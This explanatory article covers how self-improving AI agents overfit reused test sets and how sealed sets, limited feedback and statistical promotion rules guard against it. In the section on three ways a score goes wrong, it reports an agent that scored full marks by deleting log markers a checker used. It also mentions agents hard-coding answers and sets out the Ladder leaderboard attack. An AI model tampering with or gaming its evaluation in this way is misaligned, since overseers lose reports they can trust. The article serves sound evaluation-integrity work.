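# Keeping evaluation sets fresh and out of reach when agents improve themselves

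## How agents are improved against a test set

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or issuing refunds. A self-improving agent, or a program built around it, proposes changes to how the agent works, tries each change on a set of test tasks, and keeps those that raise the score. This method can produce large gains, but the more often the same tasks are used to select changes, the less a high score on them indicates about performance elsewhere. The three main remedies are to hide the tasks from whatever proposes the changes, replace the tasks regularly, and write new ones based on failures in real use.

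In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model, with its trained parameters, and a surrounding structure of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which many developers call the harness. Either part can be changed, but retraining the model is slow and expensive and affects everything the agent does. Edits to the harness are quick and easy to undo, and most of the systems below edit only the harness. The optimiser is whatever proposes the changes, whether that is the agent, another model, a search program or a person.

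### One round of the loop

In each round, the current agent attempts a batch of tasks. The optimiser reads the records of failed attempts, looks for a cause and proposes a change, such as a new instruction in the prompt or a better tool for editing files. The changed agent then attempts test tasks, an automatic check scores the results, and a fixed rule decides whether to keep the change. The next round builds on the changes that were kept. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built such a system, point out that the test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". When they ran a long search against a fixed test, the search stalled because every strong candidate looked about the same.

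For example, the developers of a customer-service agent for an online shop might write 100 selection tasks, each worth one percentage point. Each task pairs a customer's request with a check on what the agent did, such as whether it refunded the right card or kept to the returns policy. Once a week, the optimiser goes through recent failures and proposes changes, and a changed version replaces the current one if it solves more of the 100 tasks. After a year, about fifty rounds of changes will have been tested on the same 100 tasks.

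The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used test scores instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The scores came from two public test sets, or benchmarks. In SWE-bench, the agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects. Polyglot consists of smaller programming exercises in several languages.

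The starting agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of a language model with frozen parameters, a tool for running shell commands, and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. A round on SWE-bench went as follows.

1. A search program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rose with its score and fell with the number of working offspring it already had.
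2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, received the parent's code, the log of a task it had failed, its attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It returned one proposed improvement, worded as a feature request.
3. The parent carried out the request on its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted 10 tasks and, if it could still edit code, 50 more. A child that solved over 40% of these 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive went on to another 140.
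5. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

The rule for keeping a change is looser here than in the shop. An agent with a poor score stays in the archive but is less likely to be chosen as a parent for new agents. This seems to help, since the final SWE-bench score was 39.7% rather than 50.0% when Zhang and colleagues always branched from the top scorer instead. The changes the system made to itself over 80 iterations included an editor that could show a range of lines and replace a single passage, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best.

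The staged testing was meant to save money. Trying one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and a full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Selection sets for agents are small largely because testing is so expensive, and a small set is easier to overfit.

The agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, but both figures come from the tasks used to guide the search. There were at most 200 of these tasks, all from three projects (Astropy, Django and Sphinx). On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first agent and the best agent on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was 16.5 points on the full benchmark, compared with 24 on the selection tasks, even though the full benchmark included those tasks.

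The 7.5-point difference is a rough estimate of the optimism gap, which is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on untouched tasks from the same source. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so one run cannot separate the effect of selection from chance, although selection does push the error in a predictable direction.

A later experiment shows why the gap has to compare gains and not final scores. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a successor system five times on the same Polyglot split. The median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the selection tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The gains, 20.0 and 18.3 points, differ by only 1.7 points. The final scores differ by 7.3 points, which alone would suggest heavy overfitting, but the starting agent already scored 5.6 points lower on the full benchmark.

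### Development, selection and sealed sets

Such results are hard to interpret largely because the same tasks serve several purposes. It helps to separate the tasks into three sets according to what the optimiser may see.

The optimiser may read the tasks, answers and logs of every attempt in the *development set*, and may rerun the tasks any number of times. The *selection set* is used to decide which changes to keep. The optimiser should not have access to its contents, and ideally receives little information about the results beyond the decision. The *sealed set* is used only to measure the outcome, and neither its contents nor its results may reach the optimiser during the search. This last condition is easy to break without noticing. If the shop's developers look at the sealed score, dislike it and go back to last month's version, they have used the sealed set for selection and need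 a new one.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used separate data for feedback, selection and final measurement in an experiment where a language model proposed changes to a program for classifying types of forest cover. The model got unrestricted feedback from 20,000 development examples. Over 200 rounds, the experimenters evaluated candidates on a selection set of between 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and they measured the real improvement on a further 50,000 that no method could access. Their proposed method tells the optimiser only which candidate, if any, was promoted, and gives it no scores or results for individual tasks. They also require that the selection set be independent of everything that shapes the search at the start, including the development data and the first version of the system.

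Few agent experiments are this strict. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same SWE-bench tasks for development and selection, and its diagnosing model saw the private tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have scored well by hard-coding solutions. They checked logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, which is some reassurance against crude cheating but doesn't rule out subtler overfitting. *Hyperagents* partly separates selection from training. For predicting whether conferences accept papers and for grading mathematics solutions, Zhang and colleagues added a validation set to guide the choice of parents, because they expected agents that imitate human judgements to overfit the training data. For coding and robotics, they still selected parents on the training tasks.

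### Three ways a score goes wrong

An agent's score can overstate its ability for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

*Contamination* occurs when test tasks or their answers reach the agent through training data, web search, memory or files. Zhang and colleagues expect language models to have seen SWE-bench in training because it is so widely used. Developers can prevent contamination through isolation, which means keeping the tasks and answers out of the agent's reach and out of its training data. Isolation comes too late for tasks that are already public, so developers must refresh the test set with tasks that did not exist when the model was trained.

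*Adaptive overfitting* can happen without a leak. The shop keeps a reworded greeting because two borderline tasks happened to pass that week, then builds the next change on top of it. Hiding the text of the 100 tasks does not prevent this, since the scores still carry information about them. Limiting feedback helps because each round then reveals less about the particular tasks. Refreshing the set helps here too, because chance results from one set do not accumulate.

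*Tampering* means that the agent interferes with the scoring. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got full marks by removing the log markers that a checker relied on. New tasks don't help if the same broken checker marks them, so the scoring code and its records must also be isolated, in a place where the agent cannot write to them.

The optimism gap reveals adaptive overfitting because the search doesn't use the sealed tasks. It may not reveal contamination, because if the model was trained on the whole benchmark, scores on both halves are inflated from the first agent onward. A disabled checker will also inflate the sealed score if it marks both sets. A small gap therefore suggests there was little adaptive overfitting, but it doesn't rule out contamination or a disabled checker.

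Unlike the other remedies, refreshing the test set makes old and new scores hard to compare. Iacob and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced their system's learned graders partway through a search. If they kept the old graders' scores, the new graders barely changed the ranking of agents, so they had to erase those scores and use part of the budget to retest old agents. The shop would face the same choice between keeping old scores and retesting when it swapped its 100 tasks for another 100.

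### The hold-out has to match the claim

Suppose the shop does all this properly and the agent's gain holds up on a sealed set. That result still supports claims only about tasks like those in the set. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of generality that a benchmark may aim at. They argue that the more general the agent is supposed to be, the more the hold-out (the tasks set aside for the final test) should differ from the tasks used in development. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by level and counted how many had a hold-out appropriate to their level.

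| Level | What to hold out | In the shop | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | New instances of the same kind | Unseen refund requests | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Instances under changed conditions | Refund requests after the returns policy changes | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | New tasks | Warranty claims, if the 100 tasks contain none | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | New domains | Bookkeeping | 0 of 2 |

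That makes 5 out of 17 benchmarks, and the count is generous because Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit to benchmarks whose developers had only said they would add a hold-out. Seven of the 17 had no hold-out and no stated plan to add one.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, solved 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice as many as the best baseline agent from WebArena's own developers, partly by using routines hand-written for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added a fixed ending to the web address. That routine works for any new profile request on the same site, so a hold-out of new instances would not expose it. It fails if the site changes its address format, and it doesn't help on sites the developers did not foresee. Kapoor and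 colleagues do not accuse STeP's developers of wrongdoing, since their aim was to solve a known list of tasks, but the score is a misleading forecast for web tasks in general.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation on the full Polyglot benchmark uses mostly new instances. A harder test is to evolve an agent on one benchmark and run it on the other, which it never had access to. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. It achieved nearly all of the gain that came from evolving on Polyglot directly, which is good evidence that the search had found generally useful coding tools. Much less carried over in the other direction, where the agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent.

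The gains from evolving a harness may also depend on the model it runs on. The Polyglot agent evolved with o3-mini doing the exercises. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved harness scored 33.3% on the full benchmark and the original scored 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. They take this as a sign that the improvements generalise across models. The evidence is stronger on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though on the tasks used for selection. On Polyglot, the gain fell from 16.5 points to little more than one when the model changed, which looks more like a good fit between one harness and one model.

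*Hyperagents* tests agents on new tasks. In robotics, the agents wrote reward functions (formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns). During the search, these had to teach the robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to teach it to raise its body as high as possible, where the better solution is to jump and a reward for walking is no use. The median score on that test rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Zhang and colleagues also kept a whole domain, grading olympiad mathematics, out of the initial search to test whether skill at making improvements carries over to an unfamiliar field.

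The shop's claim is more modest than these, but it is harder to test than it looks. The shop wants to serve next month's customers, who will ask about products it does not sell yet and be subject to a returns policy it has not written yet. A sealed sample of last year's requests covers only the first row of the table, no matter how carefully it is guarded. The developers need requests that arrive after the change to cover the second row.

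## The theory of why a reused test set overstates progress

Even if the shop's 100 tasks are a fair sample of what customers ask, the agent's score on them will tend to rise faster than its ability. The search will also make false promotions, keeping changes that do not improve performance on the wider range of tasks. Sun and colleagues trace these to three sources.

1. *Within-round selection.* When several candidates compete in one round, chance has usually raised the winner's score.
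2. *Repeated testing.* Each further round gives another useless change the opportunity to pass.
3. *Adaptive dependence.* Earlier results on the tasks influence what the optimiser proposes later, which leads to adaptive overfitting.

Suppose the shop wrote 100 new tasks for every round. Candidates would still compete on a small sample, where the luckiest often wins, and each of the fifty rounds would still be another opportunity for error. Standard statistical corrections address both problems by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They don't cover adaptive dependence, because they assume that the choice of candidates has nothing to do with the test tasks. Adaptive dependence is the only problem the new tasks would remove, because a candidate cannot fit the chance features of tasks that did not exist when the optimiser proposed it.

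### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose an agent truly solves half of all customer requests. Its score on 100 random requests has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points, so a score of 45% or 55% would be unremarkable. The optimiser proposes 20 changes, none of which affects the true pass rate, and their scores vary independently. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring candidate will on average score about 59%, roughly 9 points above its true pass rate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

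Real candidates are rarely independent. Most are small edits to the same agent and pass or fail largely the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together with how easy the sample is. This shared luck gives no candidate an advantage over the others. If any two scores have correlation ρ, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance separates the candidates, and the winner's average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In this example, a correlation of 0.8 means that any two candidates get different results on about 10 of the 100 tasks. The average excess of the best of 20 then falls from 9.3 points to 9.3 × √0.2, or about 4.

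| Equally good candidates | Winner's excess, independent scores | Winner's excess, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 5.6 points |

The excess grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. It also shrinks slowly as the test set grows, so the shop would need 400 tasks to halve the figures in the table.

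*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated the winner's curse with 500 test items and candidates of identical quality. The best score was 1.5 points too high when a system had 3 candidates to choose from, and 4.0 points too high when it had 50. The paper also compared this system with an equally good rival that always had 3 candidates. The system outscored the rival in 48% of trials when it also had 3 candidates, and in 94% when it had 50. A leaderboard of best scores therefore partly measures how many candidates each team tried. Ordinary error bars do not correct for this, because they are centred on the inflated score. In a related simulation, the usual 95% confidence interval around the best of 50 candidates contained the true value only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed it was too high.

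The effect was much smaller when the same researchers tuned real prompts. They ran two prompt optimisers with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each run produced a shortlist of 6 or 10 prompts, which they scored on more than 1,000 questions that the optimisers had not used. By their main comparison, the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and the optimiser. However, they compared that score with the performance of an almost even mix of all the shortlisted prompts, so the difference includes any real advantage of the best prompt over the average one. When they instead estimated how well the chosen prompt would do on fresh questions, the excess was only 0.22 points.

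Ten equally good and independent prompts would have produced an excess of about 2 points on a test of that size. The real prompts had correlated scores, and some were truly better than others, so luck had less influence on which one was chosen. The 0.22 points also measure only the effect of the final choice from a shortlist, not adaptive dependence, since the optimisers had worked on different questions.

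Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN. It freezes the shortlist when the search ends and repeatedly splits an unused set of questions at random. In each split, one half determines how much weight each candidate receives, and the other half measures the weighted result. In the simulation with identical candidates, the average of these measurements was within 0.3 points of the true value. However, the estimate describes a weighted mix of candidates, while a team will normally deploy just one. SIREN also needs questions that played no part in the search, so it cannot make a test set usable again after that set has guided fifty rounds.

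### Testing over many rounds

Suppose a useless change alters the result on 10 of the shop's 100 tasks, and each of those results is equally likely to improve or worsen. The new version passes the shop's rule if at least 6 of the 10 improve, which happens 38% of the time. If the shop used new tasks every week, about 19 of 50 useless changes would pass. Even a change that lowers the agent's true score by 2 points would pass about one time in six.

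A significance test makes the rule stricter, but if each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, 50 independent tests of useless changes have a 92% chance of passing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests must meet a 0.1% threshold. In the shop's case, a new version would have to win all 10 of the tasks on which the two versions differ, while an uncorrected 5% test would require 9.

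The corrected test also rejects useful changes. A change that truly adds 4 points wins, on average, 7 of the 10 tasks with different results. It would pass the shop's original rule 85% of the time but the corrected test only 3% of the time. With a small test set, the shop must either accept many useless changes or reject most useful ones.

If the shop keeps the same tasks, the luck that helped a change pass remains in the score, and later changes have to beat that inflated score. Replacing the tasks every week prevents this inflation because the new tasks measure the current version afresh, but falsely promoted changes still fill the agent with useless instructions.

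### When earlier results shape later candidates

An attack on machine learning competitions shows how much a reused test set can overstate progress. In these competitions, participants submit answers to test questions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, while the organisers keep the correct answers secret. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the subject. For a test with n yes/no items, a slightly modified version of the attack has three steps.

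1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep every list that scores at least half, and reverse all the answers in the others, so that they score above half as well.
3. For each item, take the majority answer across the k lists, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring lists. Reversing them makes use of every submission and simplifies the calculation.

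The score of a random list on n items has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 items. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the reversals, each list therefore scores on average only 0.4/√n above half, for a score of 51.3% on 1,000 items.

The vote adds these small advantages together. On any one item, each of the k lists is right with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, independently of the others. The expected number of right answers is therefore 0.4k/√n above k/2, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The ratio of these two quantities is 0.8√(k/n), so the majority is right with a probability of about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 100 lists and 1,000 items, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. If the attacker discards the low scorers instead, about 50 lists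 remain and the vote scores about 57%.

The true accuracy of the vote is 50%, because random answers contain no information about any item outside the test. The table compares the attack with picking the best of the random lists.

| Random lists submitted (1,000 items) | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
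| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The excess from picking a winner grows with the square root of the logarithm of k, while the excess from the vote at first grows with the square root of k. Yet the attack needs only one adaptive step, because the attacker can write all the random lists in advance and only the final vote depends on the scores.

The attacker uses only the scores and never reads the test items. The attack still works when the scores are off by up to about 1/√n. Blum and Hardt tried it on a simulated leaderboard with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, while the final vote did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

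An honest analyst can also overstate a result by reusing data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which all the data are noise. The analyst has n records with d unrelated attributes, checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, and uses those signs to combine the attributes into a single index. The index's true average is zero, but its average in the same sample is about 0.8√(d/n) standard deviations above zero, or 0.25 for 100 attributes and 1,000 records. An optimiser does much the same when it tests 50 small choices of wording one at a time, picks the higher-scoring option for each and combines them in one prompt.

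### How many questions a test set can answer

Dwork and colleagues asked how many questions an analyst can put to a data set before the answers become unreliable. In their model, the analyst assigns each data point a value between 0 and 1 and asks for the average over the whole population. An agent's pass rate fits this model, with 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. The data set is n independent random draws from a fixed population, and the analyst learns about it only through the answers. The analyst may choose questions in any way, and with high probability every answer must be within a set tolerance of the true population average.

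A modest data set can answer many questions accurately if the analyst fixes them all in advance. By the standard bound, 2,000 tasks are enough to answer about 550 questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the answers are that accurate. With 4,000 tasks, the number rises to about 12 million. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the limit depends on how the answers are produced.

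| Choice of questions | Method of answering | Number of questions, for n data points |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | Plain averages | Exponential in n |
| Adaptive | Plain averages | Proportional to n |
| Adaptive | Averages with random noise added | Roughly n² |
| Adaptive | Slow algorithm that coordinates noisy answers | Nearly exponential in n |

Plain averages do so badly because an analyst can reconstruct almost the whole data set with a number of questions proportional to n. The analyst can then build one more question to fit those data points, and the plain average for it will be badly wrong. Adding noise makes the reconstruction harder. The slow algorithm is impractical because its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible data points, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for data with just 100 yes/no attributes.

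*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) show that this slowness is unavoidable. Together, they prove that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that some codes are infeasible to break.

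These theorems describe how the limits grow and are of little use for choosing the size of a test set. Dwork and colleagues also give an efficient method for questions that arrive in a limited number of rounds, where each round may depend on earlier answers. For a single round, with a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of error per question, the stated requirement is about 2.5 million data points, while the shop has 100 tasks and fifty rounds.

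The shop's setup also violates the theorems' assumptions. Its customers' requests keep changing, so there is no fixed population. If its optimiser reads the logs of failed selection tasks, it gets far more information than the averages the theorems allow for.

### Why these are worst cases

The guarantees have to hold for every possible analyst, including one whose only aim is to extract the test set. Such an attacker can set the answer to each item separately. An optimiser that is trying to improve a customer-service agent has less control, because a change such as a new instruction about refunds affects many tasks at once. The attack also starts from independent candidates with no ability, whereas successive versions of an agent have correlated scores and some of the changes help.

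The limit of n² questions also applies only if every answer must be accurate. Blum and Hardt point out that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, and their Ladder avoids the limit by releasing a new score only after a clear improvement. The method that Dwork and colleagues propose for limited rounds uses up data only when overfitting occurs, so it can last much longer if the analyst is not hostile. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that heavily reused benchmarks have produced "surprisingly little overfitting" in practice.

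Automated search can nevertheless bring an optimiser closer to the worst case. Sun and colleagues' experiment allowed up to 8 candidates in each of 200 rounds, or 1,600 per run, compared with the shop's total of about 50 in a year. The danger is greater if an agent can recognise individual tasks and store a separate answer for each, because it has the same control over every item as the attacker has.

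## The theory of limited feedback and of how long a test set lasts

An optimiser that cannot see the selection tasks can overfit to them only through the answers it receives about them, so developers can limit overfitting by limiting the answers. Suppose the shop hides its 100 tasks and each week tells the optimiser only whether it accepted the proposed change. After ten weeks there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers. If everything else that influences the optimiser stays fixed (its development data, its starting agent and its random choices), each sequence leads to exactly one agent. The search can therefore end with at most 1,024 different agents, which the developers could in principle have listed before they drew the selection tasks.

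With such a list, adaptive dependence becomes ordinary repeated testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score of one agent chosen in advance on n random tasks differs from its true pass rate by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). With N agents on the list, the probability that any of their scores is that far off is at most N times as large. Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives

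ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

The error depends on the logarithm of the number of histories N, so it can stay small even when N is very large. For 50 rounds on 5,000 tasks with δ = 5%, pass/fail answers allow 2⁵⁰ histories and give an error of 6.2 points. Exact scores can take 5,001 values in each round, which raises the error to 21 points under the same formula.

The count must include every way the tasks can influence the optimiser. A twenty-word error message from a selection task can convey more information than fifty pass/fail answers. In their experiments with research agents, Bertran and colleagues therefore kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace and used a separate evaluation program that returned only the permitted signal, rather than relying on instructions in the prompt.

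### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard compares each new score with the best one released so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard releases it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, the released score can rise at most about 20 times, however many entries a participant submits. The few rounds in which the score rose and the values it reached therefore determine the full history of released scores.

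Blum and Hardt count these histories to prove that the Ladder's error for k submissions and n items grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(k/n). They also show that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), so there is some room to improve on the Ladder.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so they also give a version that sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one. This is a lenient test, with a significance level of roughly 15%, and they call the method a heuristic. It still withstood a version of the majority-vote attack they adapted to it. Each time a random list raises the best score, later lists are less likely to beat it, so only about log k of the k lists reveal anything useful.

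If several optimisers share one test set, the feedback they receive must be counted together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues reduce the feedback further with a version of the Ladder that reports only whether a submission beat the best so far and stops after a fixed number of improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement. In a run of T queries, the other j − 1 of the first j improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, so there are C(T − 1, j − 1) possible histories by the j-th improvement. This number replaces N in the formula, and each possible improvement gets a share of the error allowance δ.

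The widths are for 50 queries, at most 7 improvements, 5,000 items and δ = 5%. They are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so for 100 items they are √50, or about 7, times as large.

| Best agent after | Possible histories | Error with 5,000 items | Error with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 1 | ±2.4 points | ±17 points |
| Seventh improvement | 14 million | ±4.7 points | ±33 points |

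If the shop's agent reached a score of 60% at its seventh improvement, its true pass rate could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. Much of this uncertainty would exist without reuse, since Hoeffding's inequality already gives ±14 points for a single agent tested once on 100 tasks. Bertran and colleagues use a sharper inequality that narrows the intervals by up to half when accuracy is far from 50%, but 100 tasks would still be too few. Their experiments, which a later section describes, suggest that one-bit feedback hinders the search very little.

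### The REUSE promotion rule

To decide whether to keep a change, developers need to know which version is better, not the exact pass rate of either. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks is much less noisy than estimating each pass rate separately. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues combined such comparisons with a count of feedback histories in a rule called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). A round on pass/fail tasks has five steps.

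1. The optimiser proposes K candidates, using its development data and the earlier promotion decisions.
2. Each candidate and the current version attempt the same n selection tasks. A task that only the candidate solves is a win, and a task that only the current version solves is a loss. Tasks with equal results don't count.
3. An exact sign test gives the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each win or loss, would come up heads at least as often as the candidate won. For 9 wins and 1 loss, this is 11/1,024, or 1.1%.
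4. A candidate passes if this probability is at most half of the error allowance for the round. The other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the gain.
5. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest measured gain replaces the current version. The optimiser learns only which candidate won promotion, if any.

The allowance for each comparison in round t, after p earlier promotions, is

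δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where α is the error level for the entire run. The p promotions can have happened in C(t − 1, p) different combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time, so there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories. Each history leads to K comparisons in the current round, which accounts for one more factor of K. The other two factors spread α over all round numbers and promotion counts, so that the total never exceeds α, no matter how long the search runs.

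Sun and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a true improvement. The sum of the lower bounds from step 4 is then a valid lower bound on the total gain. The theorem assumes that the selection tasks are a random sample from the population of interest, independent of everything that shaped the search at the start. Independence fails if the tasks were in the model's training data. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser learns about the tasks only through the promotion decisions, which is no longer true if it reads their logs.

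### How large a gain must be

The guarantee covers false promotions but does not ensure that useful changes pass. If the two versions get different results on a share d of the tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

Δ = √( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

Suppose a search has 2,000 selection tasks and 8 candidates per round, and has made 3 promotions before round 50. Each candidate's results differ from the current agent's on 10% of the tasks, and the error level is 5%. There are then C(49, 3) × 8³, or about 9.4 million, possible histories, with 8 comparisons for each. The allowance for one comparison is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the smallest detectable gain is about 5.7 percentage points. The formula for that gain is an approximation for large sets. In the exact test, a candidate that differs on 200 tasks must win at least 154 of them, a net gain of 5.4 points.

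A true gain of 5.7 points from one edit is rare in a mature agent. The developers would need about 16,000 tasks to detect a gain of 2 points at the same stage. If they choose one candidate on the development set and test only that one on the selection set (K = 1), the smallest detectable gain on 2,000 tasks falls from 5.7 to 4.9 points.

The shop's 100 tasks are far too few. A candidate that differs on 10 tasks can at best win all 10, a result a fair coin would match with a probability of 1/1,024. Even in the first round, with 8 candidates, each would need 11 wins without a loss, one more than the 10 possible. In round 50 of the search above, a candidate would need at least 48 wins without a loss.

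### Rules that ask for less evidence

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each comparison between a candidate and the current version as a series of bets. The candidate starts with a stake of 1, which grows by half after each win and shrinks by half after each loss. If the stake reaches 20, the candidate replaces the current version. For a useless change, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test can stop as soon as the result is clear, and eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20.

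The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so false promotions can still accumulate over a run. The bets are also fair only if earlier results on the same tasks have not shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn studies the effect of reuse only by experiment, and the results are encouraging. In runs with small language models where no real gain was available, the rule of accepting any higher score kept 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them false, while PACE kept fewer than one.

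*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of even one false promotion in the entire run to α. One of its schedules allows the k-th test a false-promotion probability of α/[k(k + 1)]. If α is 5%, that is 2.5% for the first test and 0.002% for the fiftieth. Failed tests count towards k, and a restart must not reset k to one. The paper's theorem requires each test to remain valid after the candidate is chosen, which new tasks would ensure. It does not justify choosing candidates by their results on a set and then counting the same results as confirmation.

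| Rule | What the 5% limit covers | Condition on the tasks | Wins needed in round 50, with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Each candidate | Earlier results did not shape the candidate | 8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, with a sign test | The entire run | Each test stays valid after the choice of candidate | 16 |
| REUSE, 1 candidate per round | The entire run | Reused, with only decisions released | 36 |
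| REUSE, 8 candidates per round | The entire run | Reused, with only decisions released | 48 |

The REUSE rows assume three earlier promotions. Most of the difference between 16 and 36 wins is the price of using old tasks again.

It may be possible to use the error allowance more efficiently. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied updates to medical software, for which new test data are scarce. They also count pass/fail histories, but they argue that dividing the error allowance equally wastes most of it on unlikely histories. Their method lets developers give likely histories a larger share, and when a change is approved, its share passes to later tests. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more useful changes than equal division did.

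### One large set or several small ones

With 1,000 tasks and 50 rounds, the shop could use the whole set in every round, or it could rotate through five sets of 200, using each for ten rounds. The table applies REUSE to both plans, assuming one candidate per round and different results on 10% of the tasks. The error allowance is 5% for the large set and 1% for each small set.

| | One set of 1,000 | Five sets of 200 |
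|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a comparison | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |
| Possible pass/fail histories by the end of a set | About 10¹⁵ | 1,024 |
| Measured gain needed in a set's first round | 2.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Measured gain needed in a set's last round | 6.6 points, after 3 promotions | 9.0 points, after none on this set |

If the optimiser gets only decisions, the large set is better throughout. The small sets greatly reduce the number of histories, but only the logarithm of that number matters, while the extra noise affects every decision directly. After a single promotion on a small set, even 20 wins out of 20 would not be enough in its tenth round.

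The advantage of the small sets is that each switch to a new set removes the adaptive dependence on the old one and the score inflation it caused. Any details of the old tasks that leaked to the optimiser also lose their value. Rotation is therefore most useful when developers doubt that the feedback is as limited as they intended.

The most extreme form of rotation is to use a new set for every test. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how many items this would take for 32 tests of whether a model's accuracy exceeds 80%, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 99.99% reliability. Separate sets need 2,536 items each, or about 81,000 in total, while one reused set needs 6,279 if the developer sees each pass/fail answer.

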